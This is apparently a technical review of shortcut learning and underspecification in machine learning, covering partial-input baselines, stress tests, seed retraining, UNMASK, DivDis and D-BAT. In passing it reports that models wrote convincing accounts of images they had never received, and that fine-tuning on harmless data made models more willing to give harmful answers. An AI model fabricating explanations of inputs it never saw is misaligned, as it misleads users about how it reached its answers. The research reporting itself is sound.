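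Asadi and colleagues instead removed every question that any of the three models under comparison had answered correctly without the image. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy questions then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. Every remaining question is one it got wrong without the image, so it is wrong again whenever it gives the same answer with the image. The low score therefore isn't evidence that it interprets images worse than guessing would. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

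### What success on partial input proves

High accuracy on partial input shows that a model can do well on the dataset without the missing part, but not that a model given the whole input ignores that part. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether full-input models do ignore it, using SNLI and a related dataset. On SNLI, the language model RoBERTa reached 70% accuracy with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. The 21-point gap suggests that the premise helps with some examples, but doesn't show how the full model handles the 70% that the hypothesis-only model got right.

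One test uses examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, with the premise rewritten so that the right label changes. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise that puts her in a green field, but follows from one that puts her in the Sahara. A model that looks only at the hypothesis would give the same answer both times. RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right, so it did use the premise, but it got only 42% right when the label changed from neutral to entailment.

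*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated this kind of test on more tasks and datasets and found, less reassuringly, that models trained on the full input sometimes do rely on the partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data. A developer who finds such cues therefore has to test whether the model itself relies on them.

Success on partial input doesn't always mean the questions are flawed, either. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning contained some shallow tricks, such as choosing the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, eliminated false options or tried to infer the missing question. When they tried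 to infer an ARC question and answered correctly, the inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly.

Such reasoning is only weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, because models in the study by Asadi and colleagues wrote convincing accounts of images they had never received. Memorised test questions are another possible explanation. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of hidden medical exam questions from the options alone, which could reflect inference, memory or both. Balepur and colleagues found no exact matches to the original questions but could not rule out memorisation.

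A dataset can contain a shortcut even if models fail when given only part of each input. For example, a hypothesis that repeats many of its premise's words might usually follow from that premise. A model can use this overlap as a shortcut only if it reads both sentences, so testing models on either sentence alone would miss it.

### Three kinds of stress test

The developer can find out what a particular model relies on by varying the suspected shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test.

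| Stress test | What the developer compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Performance on different groups within an existing test set | Group labels, and labelled counterexamples in the test set |
| Shifted | Average performance on ordinary data and on data from a deliberately different distribution | New labelled data, or a way to transform existing data without losing track of the labels |
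| Contrastive | The model's outputs on two or more versions of the same input | An edit, and knowledge of how it should affect the answer |

One stratified test compares a network's AUC for collapsed lungs with a drain to its AUC for those without. This comparison is impossible if drains and collapsed lungs always occur together in the data, but the other two kinds of test can supply the missing cases.

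Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, built a shifted test for systems that find a document to answer a question about a picture. In existing benchmarks, the picture always shows the document's main subject, and leading systems did about as well when given only the picture. In the new test set, the picture shows something related to the main subject, and the same systems did substantially worse.

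The comparison of 130 skin lesions with and without surgical ink was a contrastive test. Such a test doesn't need labels if the edit shouldn't change the answer, because any change in the answer is a fault. A contrastive test also holds everything else about the patient fixed, which a stratified test can't do.

### A calculation with matched pairs

Suppose a developer digitally removes the drain from 200 X-rays of collapsed lungs and the model changes its answer on 30 of them. The rate is 30/200 = 15%, and its approximate 95% confidence interval is

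0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.05,

or about 10% to 20%. If no answers had changed, the upper limit would have been about 3/200, or 1.5%.

The direction of the changes is informative too. Suppose 27 answers go from positive to negative and three go the other way. If the edit only added noise, both directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 times. Removing the drain therefore makes the model report a collapsed lung less often, by a net 24 cases or 12 percentage points.

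Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If the model calls 160 of the original images positive, it calls 136 of the edited ones positive, and the 95% interval for the difference is about 12 ± 5 points. With the same rates in two separate groups of 200 patients, the interval would be about 12 ± 8.5 points.

The 15% is the share of answers that changed, not the share of cases in which the model uses the drain. Erasing the drain could lower the model's confidence in a collapsed lung from 99% to 60% without changing its answer, so the developer should record the probabilities as well. Erasing a strip of similar size elsewhere in the same images would show how many answers change under any edit. The 15% applies only to the network tested, since stress-test scores can vary between networks that differ only in their random seed.

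### Using a language model to propose the shortcuts

Someone has to suspect a shortcut before they can design a test that removes it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues found a new shortcut in ImageNet, a widely used image dataset. Many of its training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every validation image, a standard network's accuracy across all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The original validation images of cartons have no watermark, and the network got only 48% of them right. That low accuracy was a clue to the shortcut, and it would have been missing if those images had shared the watermark.

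Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, automate the search for text classifiers. Their system has four main steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of unlabelled training examples and suggests surface patterns that might predict the label. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label, and repeats the check on a separate part of the data.
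3. A screening step looks at examples where the pattern is present but the true label is a different one. It keeps the pattern if the classifier predicts the associated label there more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
4. GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the pattern. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B checks that the true label hasn't changed. UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

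GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 MultiNLI examples, and the statistical step reduced them to ten. The edits confirmed nine of the ten for BERT, an older language model, and six of the ten for RoBERTa. The table shows four of the patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the associated label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Matched pairs | Average fall for BERT | Confirmed for |
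|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 points | Neither |

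Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The general point is right, but this is a weak example. The fall for BERT is about as large as the one for negation, and the test probably failed because it had only 27 pairs. "Not confirmed" here means the evidence was insufficient.

To check for false alarms, they ran the system on classifiers of film reviews. It found patterns such as "terrible" and "excellent", which express the sentiment the classifier should detect. None of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test passed the final step, and the average change in probability was under 1 point. This shows that rewording a text rarely changes the prediction by itself. However, finding no false alarms in 13 independent tests is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 21%.

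On CivilComments, the dataset of toxic comments, the edits confirmed all ten patterns. Six contained names of religious, racial or other groups that annotators had marked in the data, although UNMASK had no access to those annotations. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. Insults are often part of what makes a comment toxic, so someone still has to decide whether a model's reliance on them is a fault.

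As configured, UNMASK would miss a shortcut that is completely correlated with the label. It discards any pattern present in more than 90% of a label's examples, on the grounds that it is probably part of the label's definition. The screening step also needs counterexamples. A developer could turn off the optional 90% limit and skip to the edits, which don't need counterexamples, but the system would still miss shortcuts that are hard to express in a line of code, such as topic or writing style.

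Ravuru and Srivastava describe two related systems from 2025. SpurLens, by Hosseini and colleagues, compares the accuracy of multimodal language models on images with and without a visual cue to find cues that mislead them. Because the images are naturally occurring, the two groups could differ in other ways that affect the result. A method by Jaimes finds suspicious word pairs in SNLI and uses a language model to rewrite premises so that the correct label changes.

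### Errors that the test itself introduces

An edit can change more than the shortcut. The most serious error is changing the true label, because the model should then change its answer. A human reviewer checked 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label, including 45 of 50 in natural language inference. If 10% of inference edits changed the label, a perfect classifier's average probability for the original label would fall by 10 points, which is more than some of the effects in the table. This is a worst case, since the reviewer considered all five inference failures borderline. For three of the patterns confirmed in BERT, RoBERTa's answers also barely changed on the same edits, which would be surprising if many labels had changed.

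Edits can also leave traces that a model reacts to, as the masked pictures did. One remedy is to edit both versions. Li and colleagues use a background test in which every image shows an object pasted onto a new background. In one set, the background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other it comes from a random class. Both sets have the same cut edges, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the background's class. For a standard ImageNet network, the difference was 5.2 points. For text, Srikanth and Rudinger ran a simple word-counting model on their edited SNLI examples. It got only 16% right, so the edits had not made the new labels easy to guess from the words.

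A new test set may also contain the old shortcut. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested a classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses. It got 72% right on SNLI's own evaluation set and 88% on examples written by GPT-4, so replacing the crowdworkers with a language model had made the shortcut more useful. Chandak and colleagues found a similar result with GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of the HellaSwag benchmark. A model trained on the answer options alone reached 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

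The remedy is to run a partial-input test on the new data before relying on it. The partial-input model should be trained on the old data as well as the new, because if it succeeds on the new data after training on the old, the same patterns have survived. Designers can also remove the format that creates the shortcut. Chandak and colleagues recommend asking the question without options and using a language model to compare the free answer with a reference answer, though clues in the question itself would remain. On a set of mathematics problems, grades from this method agreed almost perfectly with exact grading (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while multiple choice scored 0.26.

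### Fixing one shortcut can increase reliance on another

After a stress test exposes a shortcut, the developer will probably try to correct the model and repeat the test. A better score the second time can be misleading. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset for telling city cars from country cars. Each image also has a city or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls, relative to images with the training proportions, when the background, the object or both don't match the car.

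| Training method | Shortcut labels in training | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT, first model trained for one pass | None | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for two passes | None | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
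| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Equal-sized groups | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The worst case came from cutting the training data to equal numbers of images for each combination of car and object. This removed all reliance on the object, but accuracy on unusual backgrounds fell 3.9 times as much as with standard training. A developer who tested only the object would have concluded that the correction worked completely. A likely reason is that the object no longer predicts the car in the reduced data, while the background still does. The reduction also discards about 90% of the images.

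JTT's results depend on when its first model stops training. After one pass through the data, a standard network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The first model's errors therefore mainly reflect the background shortcut if training stops after one pass, and reflect the object shortcut more if training continues.

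Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, did well on both shortcuts. It trains a separate final layer on each type of edited image, such as images with swapped backgrounds. Another layer estimates which type a new image resembles and weights the others accordingly. The method doesn't need shortcut labels, but the developer has to list the shortcuts in advance and have a way to edit each one.

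Whatever the method, the developer should repeat the tests for every suspected shortcut after each correction, and change shortcuts together as well as one at a time. With standard training, accuracy fell by 15.3 and 11.2 points when the background and the object were mismatched separately, but by 69.2 points when both were mismatched. The network could still get most images right with either shortcut intact. Ten suspected shortcuts would require 10 single changes and 45 paired ones, which is feasible when the edits are automatic. A shortcut that nobody suspected could still keep the model's score high in all 55 tests.

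## Retraining the same pipeline to see what the data leave open

Stress-test results can change when a developer retrains a network on the same data with a different random seed. The seed typically sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so it has nothing to do with the task. If changing the seed changes how a model behaves, the data did not determine that behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues based a test for underspecification on this idea.

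### Two epidemics with the same beginning

Their simplest example has only two unknowns. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

dS/dt = −β · S · I/N, dI/dt = β · S · I/N − I/D, dR/dt = I/D.

Here β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately.

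Suppose that 10 people in a city of one million are infected and the growth rate is 0.1 per day. Two of the many parameter pairs that give this rate are:

| | β = 0.2, D = 10 | β = 0.6, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, β − 1/D | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Infected after 30 days | about 200 | about 200 |
| Infected at the peak | about 153,000 | about 15,000 |
| Infected at some point | about 80% | about 31% |

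The peak follows from the standard formula I_max/N = 1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD), which depends on the product βD and not on the difference that can be estimated from the early data. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside information, such as how long patients carry the virus.

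The hospital archive in which drains and collapsed lungs always occur together poses the same problem.

### The protocol

For a neural network, nobody can write down the equally good solutions as neatly as this. D'Amour and colleagues therefore collect some of them by retraining:

1. Train the same pipeline several times, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed.
2. Confirm that the models have nearly the same held-out accuracy.
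3. Run every model on stress tests chosen for the application.
4. Measure how much the stress-test results vary, whether held-out accuracy predicts them, and whether the differences are systematic.

To judge whether the variation is large, it has to be compared with something, such as the spread in held-out accuracy or the gap between different network designs. The second measurement is the rank correlation between held-out accuracy and stress-test performance, which is 1 if the two rankings of the models are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A high correlation would mean that the models were not equivalent and that a developer could pick the one with the highest held-out accuracy. The third check is whether the models differ by more than random errors would produce.

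The arbitrary choice can also be which input variables to keep. Genetic risk scores add up the effects of many genetic variants, and neighbouring variants are often so highly correlated that developers keep one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye by varying which variant they kept. All of them did about equally well on a mostly British population. The scores' ranking in that population barely predicted their ranking on people outside it (a correlation of 0.135), and variants chosen by a standard heuristic transferred no better than those chosen at random.

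### What changed with the seed

The clearest results come from image classification. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger pretrained network called BiT. They tested both groups on artificially corrupted images and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across models in brackets.

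| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy on the 50,000 pixelated images had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across networks, whereas independent random errors would produce about 0.2. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks were most accurate on the corrupted ones. The spread on ObjectNet was much smaller, but a permutation test showed that it was larger than chance would explain, and pairs of ResNet-50 networks gave different answers on 51% of its images.

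Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning. Their AUC varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test set, a difference too large for the smaller sample to explain (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from the four familiar cameras but not for those from the fifth. Evidence from ten skin-disease models is weaker. Their accuracy seemed to vary systematically on one skin type (p = 0.03), but such a result could easily occur by chance when several skin types are tested.

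In the experiment most relevant to shortcuts, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They used each of the 100 resulting models to rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". They did the same for many other professions and correlated the difference between the two ratings with the percentage of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, while agreement with human similarity ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The same pipeline can therefore produce accurate models that rely much less on the stereotype than others do.

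Fine-tuning the same five copies for natural language inference gave 100 models with accuracies between 83.4% and 84.4%. Their results varied far more on HANS, a test with pairs of sentences that share many words but where one does not follow from the other. Held-out accuracy was barely correlated with these results (0.07). Results on different stress tests were also mostly unrelated to each other, so a model that avoids one shortcut may well rely on another.

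### When every seed takes the same shortcut

If all the networks trained on the X-ray archive rely on detecting drains, they will agree on both the held-out scans and new ones. They would all score similarly low on images with the drains removed, so the variation between seeds would not reveal the shortcut. Agreement is therefore no evidence that the models are sound, and simplicity bias makes it likely that they will agree on a shortcut.

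In one of their medical experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell across the ensemble, which shows that the models had generally learned to use hospital routines. Performance also varied more from model to model, which shows that the extent of this reliance depended on arbitrary choices of seed and network design.

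Rare solutions are also easy to miss. If one seed in 20 leads to a different rule, ten retrainings have a 60% chance of missing it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and 50 retrainings have an 8% chance. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that their method underestimates the problem, because they mostly varied the seed and kept the optimiser, the learning rate and other choices fixed.

### Searching for different solutions

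Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models together and penalise them for relying on the same features. Their method uses the input gradient ∇f, a list of how much a model's output would change with a small change in each part of the input. For each pair of models, the penalty at a training example x is

cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x)),

the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Suppose an X-ray had only two inputs, air and drain. A model that used only air would have the gradient (1, 0) and a model that used only the drain (0, 1), so the penalty would be 0. If the second model used both equally, its gradient would be (1, 1) and the penalty 0.5. Two models that both used only the drain would get the maximum penalty of 1.

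Real images have thousands of pixels, so models can satisfy this condition by reacting to different isolated pixels without learning anything useful. To discourage this, the researchers learn from unlabelled images how natural images vary, then add a second penalty on any part of a model's gradient that points towards an unnatural change.

The method was tested on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, each picture predicted the label perfectly. In each of the four test sets, only one picture still predicted the label, and the other three were randomised. The table gives the accuracy of the best of eight models on each test set.

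| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.8% | 50.0% | about 50% | 50.0% |
| With both penalties | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| With both penalties, then fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained on data like the test set | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

All eight standard models used the digit and performed at chance without it, so comparing seeds would have revealed nothing. The penalties produced models that used each of the other pictures. With only the first penalty, 1,024 models reached an average of 71.9% across the four test sets, while eight models trained with both penalties and fine-tuning reached 84.8%.

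Besides the labelled training data, the method needed unlabelled images to learn natural variation, and these included the test images, in which the four pictures indicate different labels. The table's results also depend on picking the best model for each test set, which takes information from outside the training data.

The same thing happened with real tissue images from Camelyon17, where the task is to recognise tumours in samples from a new hospital. Teney and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a pretrained network. Different seeds gave almost identical accuracy at the new hospital, around 68.4%. With both penalties, the best of 12 models reached 81.6%, so the network had already extracted useful features that standard training of the final layer did not use. Fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the new hospital would have been enough to rank the models almost perfectly.

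### Seeds in language model training

Many developers start from a language model someone else pretrained, so they can change only the fine-tuning seed. In D'Amour and colleagues' pronoun task, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy of BERT tended to rely on gender to a similar degree. This suggests that varying only the fine-tuning seed shows just part of the range of reliance that retraining the whole pipeline could produce.

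*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) finds a stronger effect of this kind. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small language models on artificial statements about the locations of cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two groups. Accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%, although the final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another. On questions like those used in fine-tuning, the median model scored 89%, and models that failed on mixed questions did as well as models that succeeded. Fine-tuning seeds usually mattered much less than pretraining seeds.

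Only three of the 278 models scored 40% or more on mixed questions. At that rate, a developer who trained 50 models would have a 58% chance of getting none that scored that high. Choosing by pretraining loss would hardly help, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss scored above 30%.

Yang and Park also show that agreement between models' outputs can reveal little. Training a poor model to imitate a good one's predictions on pretraining text made the two agree more often, but its accuracy on mixed questions stayed at 7%. Training it to copy the good model's internal activations, and keeping that constraint during fine-tuning, raised accuracy to 27–28%. Copying activations also helped in two larger language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but only when the activations came from deeper layers.

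The fine-tuning seed can still change individual answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 language tasks. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% and varied by less than half a point, yet two models gave different answers to 5% of the questions. On a task about word meanings, where accuracy was 68%, they differed on 21%. The test data were ordinary, so these disagreements may reflect hard questions rather than different shortcuts.

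Safety can also vary between seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), each model was fine-tuned five times on harmless instruction data and became more willing to produce harmful answers every time. The size of the increase depended on the seed, and in the most extreme case the harmfulness score was either 0.73 or 0.82. A developer who only compared seeds would miss the larger effect, because all the fine-tuned models shared it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds, notes that such comparisons remain uncommon because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

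### Adding what clinicians expect

Once retraining has shown that the data leave a behaviour open, the developer can specify that behaviour. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, did this for models that predict whether a prostate cancer patient will survive for ten years after treatment. They had records of 85,432 patients. They surveyed five clinicians and, after further discussion with one of their clinical collaborators, chose nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never raise predicted survival.

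To check a model, they set one feature to the same value for every test patient, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each possible value. Even with data from more than 68,000 patients, a model trained in the usual way broke the rule, and at some points its predicted survival rose as the cancer became more advanced. They then trained a second model constrained to follow the rule for all nine features. Both models had an AUC of 0.77, so held-out performance gave no reason to prefer the one that made medical sense.

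Vallon and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 random training samples at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constraints improved performance in the smallest samples and did not reduce it in larger ones. The two models' predictions became more alike with more data, but a difference remained. In a small experiment, six clinicians judged explanations of the models' predictions for 216 patients, and were more likely to prefer the constrained model when the two explanations differed more.

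This supports a prediction by D'Amour and colleagues. If the problem is underspecification, a correct extra requirement need not reduce held-out accuracy, because some of the equally accurate models already meet it. Removing the time of day from the inputs to their kidney pipeline likewise left ordinary performance unchanged. But a requirement rules out only the shortcuts that violate it. A survival model could satisfy all nine of the clinicians' rules and still rely too much on a patient's insurance, which was also one of its inputs.

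### Whether accuracy carries over to new data

There is a serious objection to all this concern about equally accurate models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found that those with higher accuracy on held-out data usually had higher accuracy on data from elsewhere. The relation was often close to a straight line after a standard transformation:

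Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a model with 90% held-out accuracy would have about 78% elsewhere, and one with 95% would have about 87%. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between ImageNet and a newly collected version of it, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Where this holds, choosing the most accurate model on held-out data is also the best choice for the new data.

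Miller and colleagues do not claim that the line always holds. On Camelyon17, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. Their mathematical explanation for the line also assumes that the data change in a random direction, unrelated to what the models have learned. A shortcut that stops working violates this assumption because the change affects the feature the models learned to use.

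Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, show that the relation can even reverse. They retrained the last layer of ten Camelyon17 networks with different seeds and for different numbers of passes through the data, and also trained more varied models with a diversity penalty. Within most networks, accuracy at the new hospital eventually fell as held-out accuracy rose. On Waterbirds, too, held-out accuracy and accuracy on the shifted test peaked at different points in training.

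Earlier studies could miss this because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues plotted only fully trained standard models from all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical line because the models had similar held-out accuracy but very different accuracy elsewhere.

A shortcut that predicts labels only as well as the intended feature produces a vertical line, while one that raises held-out accuracy produces a downward trend. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in text classification. Standard training scored higher than invariant risk minimisation on held-out data in all nine comparisons, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, but scored lower in all nine when the shortcut pointed to the wrong label, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

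The objection is therefore right about many ordinary changes in data, but a developer can't assume that it applies to a suspected shortcut. Unlabelled data are of limited help here. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' accuracies on old and new data lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree lie on almost the same line. A developer can then use agreement to estimate accuracy on new data without labels. When the accuracies are only weakly related, the agreement rates are too. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested many methods for predicting accuracy on new data and found that they failed on groups defined by a strong spurious correlation but worked on groups without one.

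## Training models to disagree on unlabelled data

Networks that differ only in their random seed often rely on the same shortcut, so they agree even on new cases where it gives the wrong answer. A developer can instead train several models that fit the same labelled data but answer differently on unlabelled data. A person should then label the cases where the models disagree.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) explains the idea with photographs of cows and camels. In the labelled photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a model that recognises the animal and a model that recognises the background are both perfectly accurate. A single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which model to keep.

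### How DivDis trains its heads

Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. The heads share the features that the rest of the network extracts, but each gives its own answer. Besides the labelled photographs, the method needs an unlabelled set that includes some unusual combinations, such as cows on sand. Nobody has to know which photographs those are. Training minimises

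total loss = Σ L_label(i) + λ₁ · Σ L_MI(i, j) + λ₂ · Σ L_mix(i),

where i and j stand for heads and the developer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

L_label is the ordinary classification loss on the labelled photographs, so every head learns to classify cows on grass and camels on sand correctly. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs:

L_MI = Σ over answers a and b of p(a, b) · log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))].

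Here p(a, b) is the share of photographs for which one head answers a and the other answers b, p(a) is the share for which the first head answers a, and p(b) is the share for which the second answers b. The result is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's.

Suppose the unlabelled set has equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If both heads classify by background, they always output the same label, and the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, each of the four pairs of labels occurs for a quarter of the photographs. Since 0.25 = 0.5 × 0.5, every logarithm in the mutual information is zero, and so is the penalty.

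Lee and colleagues chose not to reward disagreement directly because a head can disagree with another by giving the opposite answers on the unlabelled photographs while still relying on the background. Minimising mutual information doesn't reward this, because two heads that always give opposite answers also score 1 bit.

L_mix rules out a degenerate solution. A head that calls every unlabelled photograph a cow is statistically independent of any other head, because its answer never varies. L_mix therefore compares the head's mix of answers with an expected mix q, usually the one in the labelled data:

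L_mix = Σ over answers a of p(a) · log₂ [p(a) / q(a)].

If the developer expects equal numbers of cows and camels, the constant head gets a penalty of 1 bit, and a head that answers "cow" half the time gets none.

### Choosing a head with a few labels

After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads' predicted probabilities differ. A person labels the top few, and the developer keeps the head that is most accurate on them. When two heads disagree about whether a photograph shows a cow or a camel, exactly one of them is right, so every label helps decide between them. Labelling at random takes more work, because most of the labels go to ordinary photographs on which the heads agree. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, though one was enough on a dataset of digits joined to photographs. They also suggest choosing a head by looking at heatmaps of what each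 one relies on, which takes no new labels.

A single model's uncertainty is a poor way to choose which examples to label. As *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains, a model that has learned a shortcut also bases its confidence on that shortcut. A classifier that relies on backgrounds would be confident that a photograph of a cow on sand shows a camel, so a developer who asked for labels only on uncertain cases would skip that photograph.

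Confidence also doesn't show which of several models is best. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that adjust a trained network to new, unlabelled images by making its predictions more confident. Five runs with different seeds ended with almost the same average uncertainty (0.241 to 0.249), but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The paper's remedy is to adjust several copies of the network in different directions and average their predictions, which improved accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. Averaging needs no labels, but it wouldn't settle how to classify the cow in the desert if one model gave "cow" a probability of 100% and the other gave "camel" 100%, because the average would be 50% for each.

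### Results without labelled counterexamples

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds whose labelled images show only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Every method in the table used two heads or two models.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ensemble with a penalty on similar gradients | 33.4% |
| Ordinary ensemble, choosing a model from labels on disputed images | 36.0% |
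| DivDis | 82.4% |

Labels did little for the ordinary ensemble, presumably because both of its models had learned the background and neither was worth choosing.

The unlabelled data included counterexamples from the original validation set of 1,199 images, half of which show a bird on the unusual background. DivDis therefore had about 600 unlabelled counterexamples to learn from, as well as the labels it requested. The experiment shows that a developer can do without labelled counterexamples in training, but it doesn't show that the method works when no available image breaks the correlation.

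With those unlabelled images and only four labelled ones, DivDis did better than two other methods given 128 labelled images. One of these methods added the labelled images to standard training, and the other retrained the last layer on them. On tumour images from a new hospital in Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

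### Rewarding direct disagreement

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains separate models one after another. The first gets standard training and will probably learn the background. The second has to fit the same labels, but each unlabelled photograph adds a penalty for agreeing with the first:

penalty = −ln [p₁(cow) · p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) · p₂(cow)],

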